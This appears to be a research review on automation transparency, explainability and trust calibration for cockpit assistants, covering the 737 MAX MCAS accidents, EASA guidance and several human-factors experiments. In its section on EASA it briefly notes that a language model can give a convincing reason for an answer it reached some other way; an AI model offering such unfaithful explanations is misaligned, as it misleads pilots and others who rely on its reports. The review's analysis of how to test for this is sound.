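The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that Boeing added to the 737 MAX. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high, it could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. Fortune (2018) reported that this would lower the chance of a stall and a loss of control. Boeing counted 1,131 deaths in loss-of-control accidents from 2008 through 2017, more than in any other category. An article in Microsoft's magazine for software developers mentions that MCAS has also been described as an enhancement that made the MAX fly and feel like the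 previous 737. By that description, Boeing wanted MCAS to be transparent in the way an exoskeleton is.

*The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020) describes two crashes. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor activated the MCAS software, which repeatedly worked against the pilots' commands. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on only one at a time.

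In *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022) call the accidents "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". They chose the case because research on transparency had many definitions, models and experiments but no reflection on what real crews had experienced. They also looked for lessons for nuclear power and other hazardous industries.

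Before the first crash, Boeing's crew manuals did not describe MCAS, so pilots had no mental model of it. No light or message showed when it was active. Pilots could see the trim wheels beside them turning as the stabiliser moved, but another automatic system, also present on earlier 737s, turned the same wheels in normal flight, so the movement alone did not show that MCAS was active. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the fleet, including the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia. The flight deck also gave no indication that MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after a pilot used the electric switches to raise it.

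At the same time, the false reading made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's and set off a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to find the cause with several alarms going off, and each activation of MCAS could last almost ten seconds.

The most useful disclosure in that time would probably have been a level 1 message that MCAS was moving the nose down. It would have shown which system was responsible, and a pilot could have read it in a second or two. But the name would have meant nothing to a pilot who had never heard of MCAS. A level 2 message that the two sensors disagreed could have been just as short and would have helped explain the stall warning and the conflicting speeds. At level 3, a warning that MCAS would act again could have kept the pilots from thinking they had solved the problem when the nose came up. A full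 account of how MCAS worked would have been useful in training, but nobody could have read it during the emergency.

The evening before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They did not know about MCAS either, but with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. This complicates the case for disclosure because it shows that a crew could find the right action without knowing the cause, although this crew had a third person who was free to think about the problem.

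Before the second crash, Boeing and the US regulator had warned airlines about the fault. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. Flight recorder data indicate that they then switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Knowing more about the system did not prevent the crash, perhaps because the crew had too little time left to use that knowledge.

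Better displays might have given both crews more time, but the underlying fault was in the design. The article in Microsoft's magazine suggests using both sensors and disabling MCAS when a pilot trims the other way. Neither change requires a pilot to diagnose anything. Endsley testified to the US House of Representatives that accidents often result from designs that ignore people's capabilities and limitations, and that blaming pilots does not fix those designs.

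### Operational explainability at EASA

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) defines operational explainability as giving pilots and other users understandable information on how a system came to its results. It deals separately with the information that engineers and accident investigators need. *Operational explainability of AI* (Würfel, 2026) applies the idea to airline cockpits as part of DLR's work on a decision-support system for crews. In Würfel's definition, pilots must be able to understand, while carrying out their tasks on the flight deck, how the AI calculated its results.

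EASA's term is broader than Endsley's "explanation". It covers information that users receive before the system acts, much of which Endsley would call transparency.

How much explanation EASA expects depends on the system's role. A tool that only makes nearby traffic easier to see needs nothing beyond the existing rules for cockpit displays. Specific guidance on explanations begins at the next level, and EASA's example of that level is an assistant that recommends a diversion. A fully autonomous aircraft would need no operational explanations, because it would have no user to receive them.

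Explanations must be clear, unambiguous and relevant. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person who receives it can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. By this definition, "the storm forecast is two hours old" is relevant, but "Airport B is the best option" is not. EASA lists other information that might be relevant, including the system's goal, the weight it gave to each factor, its data sources and any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. Such trade-offs could matter a great deal in a diversion. If an airline has set its assistant to favour airports where it has ground staff, a crew who don't know this may mistake a commercial preference for a safety judgement.

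EASA recognises that a long explanation can overload the user and a short one can leave out too much. It therefore wants developers to adjust the detail to the user's expertise, the situation and the user's trust in the system. A user who trusts the system may accept less detail, while one who doesn't may ask for more. This plausibly describes what people want, but it is a risky design rule, because a crew who trust the assistant too much would get the shortest explanation and are the least likely to ask how old the forecast is.

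EASA counts training as "latent explainability", since pilots can use what they learned beforehand to interpret what the system does. An AI system that could lower the undercarriage should inform the crew before doing so, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens. That makes sense if the decision is right, but the 737 MAX crews were also in a time-critical situation and urgently needed to know what was moving the stabiliser. A separate objective partly addresses this by requiring developers to inform users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. Developers should also design the system to measure its confidence in each output and to check that its inputs are within the range for which they have established its performance.

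EASA also asks developers to ensure that explanations are valid, but Issue 02 covers this in one sentence and suggests no way to demonstrate validity. An explanation can be clear, relevant and well timed without describing how the system reached its result. For instance, a language model can write a convincing reason for an answer it produced in some other way. Pilots would struggle to detect this in flight, so the developer has to test for it beforehand.

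Issue 02 is guidance and does not bind developers. NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA published on 10 November 2025, is a step towards binding rules. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The part of the Act it responds to requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. It also requires designs that help the people overseeing a system stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

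EASA's proposal does not yet apply these ideas to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first of two stages. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules, and that operational explainability should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. EASA's rulemaking plan includes changes to all related certification specifications, so explainability could become a condition for approving a cockpit assistant.

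In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. It also warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

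The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses such as aircraft systems and air traffic control. Taken literally, this would exclude most large neural networks, because even their developers cannot fully follow the processing. EASA's test of relevance requires only that pilots have enough information to judge whether a recommendation is appropriate. Developers would still have to show, in trials with pilots, that the pilots can recognise a bad recommendation.

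## What transparency does to situation awareness and workload

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, five found that transparency improved it on at least one measure, four found no difference, and none found that transparency made it worse.

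More than half of the 17 experiments concerned military tasks, mostly with unmanned vehicles or ground troops, and only two concerned civil aviation. Twelve tested students or other people with no experience of the job. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not pool the results because some experiments reported too few statistics, so they compared the direction of each finding. This method gives an experiment with 10 participants the same weight as one with 176.

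### Which displays helped

The table covers most of the SA results, including scores from SAGAT's direct questions and SART's self-ratings.

| Task | What the more transparent version added | Effect on SA |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a robotic member of an infantry squad | Hazards, constraints and uncertainty | Better comprehension and projection |
| The same task in another experiment | The factors underlying what the display already showed | No difference |
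| Supervising several unmanned aircraft (two experiments) | Each aircraft's past, present or planned path, or messages about what it could do | Better |
| Planning missions for a helicopter and unmanned aircraft | Reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty | Better on SAGAT, no difference on SART |
| Running a nuclear plant | Which equipment had failed | No difference on SART |
| Running a nuclear plant | Which equipment had failed and why, partly in speech | Better on SART |
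| Running a nuclear plant with automation of the whole plant | Separate displays of the automation's past and current actions | No difference on another test, the Process Overview Measure |
| Guiding a robot around obstacles | The purpose of each turn | No difference |

SA mostly improved when the display added something that operators would have struggled to work out for themselves, such as where an unmanned aircraft was going to fly or why a pump had stopped. The robot's extra messages added very little. People hardly needed to hear that it was avoiding a collision when it already told them that it saw an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. This pattern is only a guess from a handful of experiments, and it does not explain why the second squad experiment found no effect.

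Skraaning and Jamieson ran the three nuclear plant experiments with licensed operators. In the first two, the display showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster to faults and rated the task as less complex. In the third, operators had to look at separate displays to follow the automation, and they noticed fewer deviations in the plant than operators without those displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. The automation also differed between the experiments, so the position of the information may not be the only cause of the different results.

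Only two of the experiments in the review found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested on the display for longer, which could mean that it took more effort to understand or that there was more on it to look at. In the other, which used the guided robot, NASA-TLX ratings rose mainly on the physical demand item, and the researchers attributed this to the extra reading. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

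### Judging a recommendation

In six of the experiments, people had to accept, reject or choose between an agent's proposals, as a crew would with the diversion assistant. None of the six found a change in workload. In three, people with the more transparent display were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. This improvement is the most encouraging result in the review for cockpit assistants, because a crew needs to recognise a bad recommendation even when they cannot answer every question about the flight.

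Only one of these six experiments, Roth and colleagues' study of a helicopter working with unmanned aircraft, measured SA. An agent proposed mission plans, and participants checked them for violations of the constraints they had been given. The more transparent version added symbols for the events that had led the agent to intervene, the outcomes it predicted and its uncertainty. With this version, participants scored higher on SAGAT and judged the proposals faster, but their SART ratings did not change.

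Direct questions showed a gain in SA here that SART self-ratings did not. This fits Endsley's conclusion that self-ratings reflect confidence more than SA. It also weakens the null results elsewhere in the review that depend on SART alone.

The review's abstract describes a promising effect on SA when people respond to proposals, but in the discussion van de Merwe and colleagues say they have too little data to draw a conclusion about SA in such tasks. They are right, because one experiment with conflicting measures is not enough. Their list of experiments with expert participants includes nuclear operators, airline pilots and drivers but no helicopter crews, so the result may not apply to people who fly such missions for a living.

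In another of the six experiments, the airline pilots acted as ground operators who had to find somewhere for aircraft to land when the planned destination was unavailable. They checked the software's proposed diversions less when the software was more transparent. This saves time when the proposal is good, but it is worrying if the pilots checked less because the display looked convincing.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

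Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. At a desktop computer, the aviators did four tasks at once: putting out warning lights, retuning radios when they heard their callsign, holding a drifting circle on a target and pumping fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. It could take over a task when the estimate rose too high and hand it back when the estimate fell too low. The software performed the task slightly better than a novice would.

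Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display and handoff. The opaque display had only switches for the automated tasks. The transparent display added a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act, and it gave the aviator some control over how the software made decisions. In a voluntary handoff, the software suggested a change and the aviator decided. In a forced handoff, the software made the change itself.

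| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

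Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and lowered both comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays as the default in flight, with transparency mainly for training or on request. But their averages support only the claim about comprehension, which was 0.78 with the opaque display and 0.70 with the transparent one. Projection was higher with the transparent display, at 0.63 compared with 0.29. The aviators also multitasked more efficiently and did better on the warning lights with the transparent display. Their workload ratings hardly differed between displays, both on the NASA-TLX and when collected every 30 seconds during the task.

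The scoring may have caused the confusion. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. An efficiency of 0.83 became −0.83, which is lower than −0.62 and therefore means less workload on their scale. The statistical test behind their main conclusion combines ten measures, so it can show that the displays produced different patterns of scores, but not which display was better. Unless the columns of their results table are mislabelled, the recommendation to use opaque displays does not follow from the data.

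The gain in projection is also less impressive than it looks, because one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. That tests knowledge of the experiment's routine more than foresight about a flight. One comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who had handed over a task themselves would be likely to remember it, which may be why comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and only 0.64 with forced ones.

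Comprehension was lowest, at 0.57, when the software took tasks without asking and the aviators had the transparent panel. The panel showed the rule for taking a task, but the aviators also needed to keep track of which tasks the software had taken. A short message at each handoff might have helped them more than a continuous graph of their estimated workload. SART again showed no difference between the displays.

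### A checklist that runs itself

In *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic task and interviewed the pilots afterwards. Four pilots flew alone in a simulated Airbus A330, as if a colleague had become incapacitated. The paper calls all four professional pilots, but lists them as two military pilots, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. During the cruise, the oil in one engine overheated, and an intelligent assistant began the engine shutdown checklist.

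The display marked completed items in green, unfinished items in amber and the current item in white. A timer counted down before each automatic action, and the pilot could interrupt. In some runs a recorded voice described the actions, or the throttle lever moved by itself. The pilots began some runs in their seats and others away from them, so that when they returned they had to work out what the assistant had done.

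The assistant disclosed its actions step by step, but the pilots still found it hard to follow. One described spending "a certain amount of your capacity to watch what the computer is doing". The same pilot could not concentrate on flying while reading the checklist, and then had to take over a half-finished procedure when the assistant reached a step it could not perform. Another realised that an action had been left to the pilot only after the timer ran out and nothing happened. A label showing whose turn it was would have prevented this and required almost no attention.

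Timing was a harder problem, as all four pilots were concerned that the intervals were too short for them to consider an action before it happened. The pilots had suggested the timings themselves in an earlier workshop, which is a good argument for testing even pilots' estimates in a simulator before relying on them. Longer delays would have given them more time to check, but one pilot pointed out that a long countdown draws the eye "to the expense of almost everything else". Some suggested a button that would start the automatic actions when they were ready. They could then begin the descent and speak to air traffic control first, which they considered more urgent than shutting down the engine.

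The voice caused trouble because pilots also need to hear the radio. They mostly preferred tones, with speech only for important events or on request. Saunders and colleagues still conclude that spoken messages supported greater awareness overall. But they did not score SA, and the interviews do not show whether pilots who disliked the voice still learned more from it. The interviews also do not show how much effort came from following the assistant and how much from flying alone with a failing engine.

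### Level of information and type of guidance

Transparency experiments often add information in steps, so it is hard to tell whether people benefit from a particular kind of information or from how the display presents it. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tried to separate these two effects. They recruited 180 people aged 18 to 34 online for a game in which players defend cities by shooting down missiles. Some missiles would miss the cities anyway, and moving clouds hide part of the screen.

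Each group of 30 players saw one of six graphics, two for each level of the SAT model. The three levels cover what an agent is doing, why, and what to expect next. At each level, the researchers classed one graphic as descriptive, because it informed the player's own decision, and the other as prescriptive, because it guided the player towards a choice. The table shows how each graphic changed performance compared with playing unaided. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when players hit threatening missiles without also hitting harmless ones.

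| SAT level | Graphic | Researchers' label | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes marking missiles as threats or non-threats | Prescriptive | −0.04 |
| 1 | Numbers showing which missiles to target first | Descriptive | +0.05 |
| 2 | Squares that were larger for more important threats | Prescriptive | +0.04 |
| 2 | Paths of the missiles | Descriptive | +0.04 |
| 3 | Lines showing the agent's planned order of targets | Prescriptive | −0.08 |
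| 3 | Graph of current performance and its trend | Descriptive | +0.01 |

Daronnat and colleagues say in their abstract that level 1 graphics improved performance, but only the numbers did, and the shapes at the same level made players slightly worse. The researchers also favour descriptive graphics, which raised the score by an average of 0.03, while prescriptive graphics lowered it by the same amount. This difference depends on labelling the numbers descriptive and the shapes prescriptive. Those labels are debatable, because numbers that show a player what to shoot first seem prescriptive, and shapes that identify threats seem descriptive. Swapping these two labels makes the averages for the two types equal.

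The results are better evidence about the individual graphics than about levels or types. Players who saw the agent's plan hit nine percentage points fewer of the threatening missiles than they had when unaided. The agent was not aiming on the players' behalf in these sessions, so its plan gave them information about the agent but little about the missiles. Drawing the missiles' paths helped players with the task itself. Similarly, in a cockpit, showing how the storm is moving may help a crew more than showing the order in which the assistant compared the airports.

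The six groups did not differ significantly in their workload ratings or in their scores on a three-item version of SART. The questionnaire may have missed a difference in SA, but the groups' different performance does not prove that their SA differed, because a graphic can improve someone's aim without improving their understanding.

### When disclosure costs time

Adding information to a display gives pilots more to read but can save them time searching for it. Suppose a pilot in the diversion needs 20 seconds to find the age of the storm forecast in the weather message. If the assistant printed the age beside its recommendation, the pilot might read it in two seconds. A pilot who would have looked it up saves 18 seconds, and one who would not have looked loses two. The extra line saves time on average if more than one pilot in ten would have looked. The others lose two seconds but learn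 that the forecast is old, which is worth the delay when they have 15 minutes of spare fuel.

Adding more lines reduces the time saved. Ten lines of this kind would take 20 seconds to read, so a crew who needed only one of them would save no time. They would also have to work out which line mattered.

This may be why the experiments had different results for speed. Transparency sped up responses in two of the experiments with proposals that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, slowed them in one and made no difference in another. Roth and colleagues' participants had to search the plans for broken constraints, and the symbols probably shortened that search. If people can already judge a proposal from a few facts, extra reasons mostly give them more to read.

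Reading an explanation takes time and keeps the pilot from watching something else. The same fact can add more workload in one form than in another. A pilot can read a printed line when there is a free moment, usually in one look, but a countdown needs repeated looks, and a spoken message can arrive while a controller is talking. Putting the information where the pilot already looks also reduces the workload, as the nuclear experiments suggest.

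### What small samples can show

A trial of the JARVIS assistant should provide better evidence from commercial pilots. DLR (2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. The assistant, developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing, helped with air traffic control clearances during taxi and take-off, decisions during cruise, and preparations for landing. Each pilot went through three situations with and without the assistant. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their flight decisions, and assessed their workload and SA.

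DLR described the design in November 2025 without giving results, and CORDIS reported that the team was still evaluating the data. The trial is partly meant to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. However, DLR describes comparing pilots with and without the assistant, so any improvement in SA could come from the assistant's help with the task rather than its transparency.

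About 20 pilots are enough to detect a large effect when each one tries both conditions. In the Army experiment, NASA-TLX workload scores varied between aviators with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If the change in a person's score between displays varies by about as much, a simple comparison with 24 people would detect a true difference of six points more than four times in five, but a difference of three points only about three times in ten. The similar workload ratings in that experiment are therefore good evidence against a large increase in workload from the panel, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it, because a small effect usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has made it look bigger.

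Four pilots are too few to estimate an average effect, but they can still expose faults in a design. A fault that would trouble one pilot in four has a 68 percent chance of troubling at least one of four randomly chosen pilots. For a fault that would trouble one in 20, the chance is 19 percent with four pilots and 66 percent with 21. All four of Saunders and colleagues' pilots objected to the timing, so that problem is probably common among pilots using that design. If none of them objected to some other feature, that would be much weaker evidence that pilots rarely have trouble with it.

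Daronnat and colleagues had 180 players, but none of them needed to know anything about flying, and testing more players like them would not show how explanations affect experienced pilots. A pilot might get less from an explanation because it repeats what the pilot already knows, or more because the pilot can see what is missing from it.

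## Trust, reliance and calibration

A pilot who understands a recommendation still has to decide whether to follow it. Most research on that decision builds on a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, who defined trust as the attitude that a system will help people achieve their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The crew in the diversion are uncertain because they don't know exactly when the storm will reach Airport A, and vulnerable because a bad choice could use up their 15 minutes of spare fuel.

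Reliance refers to whether the crew accept, check or reject the recommendation. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A pilot who distrusts the assistant may accept its advice because there is no time to check it, and one who trusts it may still check because the airline's procedures require it. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do.

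### What trust should match

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's reliability. Too much trust can lead to misuse, in which people rely on a system more than its reliability justifies, and too little can lead to disuse, in which they ignore a system that would have helped them. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley discussed both problems in 1997, and Lee and See connected them to trust.

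In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues summarise calibration as a match between trust and the user's understanding of what the system can do. This is too broad, because a pilot who wrongly believes a poor system is excellent, and trusts it accordingly, would count as well calibrated. But when they define misuse, they compare trust with the system's actual capability, which is the comparison that matters for safety.

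Ordinary questionnaires make it hard to tell whether a pilot's trust matches a system's reliability. If a pilot rates "I would feel comfortable relying on the system" 5 out of 7, there is no way to tell whether that is too high for a system that is right 90 percent of the time. Asking pilots how often they expect the system to be right would put trust and reliability in the same units. A pilot who says 95 percent about a system that is right 80 percent of the time overestimates it by 15 percentage points. Most experiments on explanations use agreement ratings instead, so they can show that trust rose or fell but not whether it ended up too high.

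Lee and See also distinguished the resolution of trust from its specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A crew might reasonably trust the assistant's fuel calculation more than its storm prediction, and trust the storm prediction more when the forecast is recent, but a single trust rating for the whole assistant would not show these differences.

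Trust in a system can rest on information about its purpose, process and performance, a distinction from Lee and See that Chen and colleagues cite in their update of the SAT model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). An explanation mainly informs pilots about process. A pilot can therefore come to trust a system because its reasoning sounds sensible, without learning anything about its performance, such as how often it is right.

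### Four outcomes

When a person can only accept or reject advice, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Pilot accepts** | Correct acceptance | Misuse |
| **Pilot rejects** | Disuse | Correct rejection |

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) uses "misuse" and "disuse" to describe individual decisions. This makes them easy to count, but one case of misuse does not prove overtrust. A pilot with no time to check may be wise to accept advice that is usually right, and will sometimes accept wrong advice as a result.

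Suppose an assistant gives advice in eight cases, each with two possible plans, and is right in five. The table compares three invented pilots.

| Pilot | Right advice accepted (of 5) | Wrong advice rejected (of 3) | Advice accepted in total (of 8) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 0 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Catches most of the errors | 4 | 2 | 5 | 75% |
| Doubts the wrong cases | 2 | 0 | 5 | 25% |

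The first pilot agrees with the assistant every time and makes the wrong decision in three cases out of eight, so high agreement is not a success in itself. Agreeing about as often as the assistant is right is not enough either. The second and third pilots both accept five recommendations out of eight, which matches the assistant's reliability, but one of them makes three times as many correct decisions as the other.

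A better display should raise correct acceptances or correct rejections without lowering the other, and ideally it should raise both. A display that only makes people more likely to accept advice will raise correct acceptances but lower correct rejections. Suppose pilots accept 80 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice with an old display, and 90 and 60 percent with a new one. Over the eight cases, five with right advice and three with wrong, they would accept an average of 6.3 recommendations instead of 5.2. A developer might report this as greater acceptance, although the average number of correct decisions would fall slightly, from 5.8 to 5.7.

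Reliance is harder to score in real diversions because a crew with several airports to choose from can rightly reject the assistant's choice and then pick a worse one. Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice also have different consequences. Rejecting good advice may only delay the crew by a few minutes, but that delay matters more when they have little time.

### NASA's diversion planner

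In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, airline pilots acting as ground operators checked proposed diversions less when the software was more transparent. This experiment is probably the closest published test to the diversion in this report. The participants were 12 captains and first officers, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of flight experience. They used the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which NASA was developing to help ground operators support aircraft with reduced crews.

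In each scenario, a pilot had to find a landing site for six aircraft under time pressure. The planner assessed runways within 200 nautical miles of each aircraft. It considered factors such as weather, crosswind, runway length and surface, terrain, and how many people lived under the approach path, and recommended the runway with the lowest estimated risk.

The pilots saw three versions of its recommendations:

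- The basic version gave the airport, runway, runway length, type of approach and distance.
- The second version added the estimated probability of landing successfully on the first attempt.
- The third version added the probability and a few statements of the reasons, covering the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing.

In every version, the pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts themselves and ask the planner to assess other runways. Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design*, a second paper on the same experiment, that a 55 percent chance of success meant a 45 percent chance of having to break off the approach and try again, not a 45 percent chance of crashing.

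Each pilot handled two scenarios with each version, or 36 aircraft altogether. The researchers called half of the aircraft low-risk, meaning that the recommended landing had a probability of success between 0.8 and 1. The other half were high-risk, meaning that the best available option had a probability of success between 0.4 and 0.65.

Pilots rated their trust on seven items after using each version. Trust was highest with the version that gave reasons and lowest with the basic version, and the differences between the three versions were statistically significant. But Lyons and colleagues report that pilots rated the basic version lower when they saw it after one of the others. Some of the effect may therefore come from pilots missing information they had just been using, which would not affect a pilot who had only seen the basic version. There were only about two pilots for each of the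 six possible orders, too few to measure how large this effect was. Lyons and colleagues also count 13 pilots, one more than Sadler and colleagues, and neither paper explains the difference.

The software recorded whether the pilots checked the weather or charts for the recommended airport, and whether they looked into any other airport.

| What pilots did | Basic version | With the probability, with or without reasons |
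|---|---|---|
| Checked the recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Checked the recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

Checking fell from 62–65 percent with the basic version to 28–44 percent with the other two. Almost all of the drop came when the probability was added. Adding the reasons did not reduce checking further, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the reasons had little or no influence on whether pilots checked.

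This matters because the pilots had no way to check the probability. A statement that the crosswind is close to the aircraft's limit can prompt a pilot to look at the latest wind report, but "there is a 90 percent chance of success" gives only the planner's estimate of how well its own recommendation will work. The pilots seem to have used the number as a substitute for checking. They may have had a good practical reason, since they had six aircraft to land and it made sense to spend their time on those with poor prospects.

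The pilots were also selective about what they trusted. When the planner gave a high-risk aircraft a poor chance, they checked the underlying data less than they had with the basic version, but they still looked for another airport about three-quarters of the time. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots believed the planner's risk estimate but did not believe it had found the best option. This looks like specificity in Lee and See's sense. A simpler explanation is that a pilot given a 50 percent chance will look for something better regardless of the source, because looking takes little effort and can avoid a missed approach, which may have serious consequences.

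### Agreement without a wrong answer

Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency on pilots' agreement with the planner, although their abstract and conclusion both say that agreement rose with transparency. They also report in the abstract that pilots checked more when risk was high, but that difference (49 percent compared with 43 percent) was not significant either. There is much stronger evidence that pilots checked less as transparency increased.

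An effect on agreement may have gone undetected, because there were only 12 pilots and they already followed about 79 percent of the recommendations in the basic version, which left little room for an increase. However, only two pilots accepted every recommendation for high-risk aircraft when the system included both the probability and the reasons, compared with six when it included only the probability and five with the basic version. The reasons may have given some pilots something specific to disagree with, but with so few pilots, the difference could easily be due to chance.

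The risk to the aircraft affected how often pilots agreed with the recommendations, but agreement rose with risk according to the paper's results section and fell according to its discussion. The percentages support the discussion, since pilots followed 79 to 95 percent of the recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73 to 86 percent for high-risk aircraft.

Even a clear rise in agreement would not have shown better calibration. The planner always recommended the best option by its own algorithm, and the researchers included no deliberately wrong advice, so a pilot who accepted everything would have earned a perfect score by the algorithm's standard. The researchers also had no independent judgement of where each aircraft should have gone. A pilot who chose a different airport may have had a good reason, since several said in interviews that they would consider whether an airport had facilities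 for their airline.

Whether the drop in checking is good or bad therefore depends on how often the planner is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, that a check always exposes the error, and that pilots are no more likely to check wrong advice than right advice. Pilots who check 63.5 percent of recommendations, the middle of the range for the basic version, will miss about 18 errors. Pilots who check 36 percent, the middle of the range for the other versions, will miss 32 but make 275 fewer checks, nearly all of which would have found nothing. If the planner were wrong only once in 1,000 times, checking less would probably be worth it, at least when the pilot has five other aircraft to land.

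In interviews, many pilots complained that they had to go through several menus to find the weather and the charts, and wanted this information to appear with the recommendation. That might have saved time and led them to check more often with every version. One pilot also proposed a method for choosing airports that was effectively the planner's own. Either that pilot had missed the explanation or it had not made the method clear, and Sadler and colleagues took the remark as a sign that the display needed work.

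### Advice that was sometimes wrong

Testing calibration requires advice that is wrong some of the time. Two experiments on unmanned vehicles used such advice, though with students instead of pilots. The earlier one is reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup, and the participant chose between them. Participants used three displays, which added the levels of the SAT model one at a time.

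Participants made the best decisions when the agent disclosed all three levels. They were better at following the agent when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong, and they took no longer and reported no more workload. They also trusted the agent more as it disclosed more. Unlike in the NASA experiment, there is evidence here that the extra trust came with better decisions.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task in which people defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. IMPACT was a US military research project on managing many vehicles at once. In its first experiment of this kind, 53 students received advice that was wrong in three cases out of eight, so a student who accepted all of it would have scored 62.5 percent. All the displays included the agent's reasoning. One also showed predictions,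 and the fullest showed predictions and their uncertainty.

Correct acceptances and correct rejections were both highest with the fullest display. This suggests that the students became better at telling right advice from wrong, since correct rejections should have fallen if disclosure had only made them more willing to agree. They took longer to decide with the fuller displays, which Chen and colleagues attribute to reading and processing the extra information, but their workload ratings did not rise. The extra time is reasonable on a task with time to spare, but in flight, unlike in this experiment, taking longer to decide burns fuel.

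Chen and colleagues call following right advice and rejecting wrong advice "trust calibration", but their result is better described as more accurate reliance. The students' ratings of trust in the agent's ability to analyse information rose with disclosure, although the agent was equally unreliable throughout. It is unclear from the ratings whether this increase improved calibration. It brought trust closer to the agent's reliability if the students trusted the agent too little at first, but made calibration worse if they already trusted it too much, even though their decisions improved.

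Disclosure could plausibly improve decisions because people sometimes have information that the agent lacks, and they can use it to correct the agent only if they know what the agent took into account. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent reports that its plan accounts for three constraints, and an operator who knows that one no longer matters tells the agent to ignore it. In the diversion, a controller might tell the crew that the runway at their destination will reopen in ten minutes. If the assistant lists the closure among its reasons, the crew can see at once that its recommendation is out of date.

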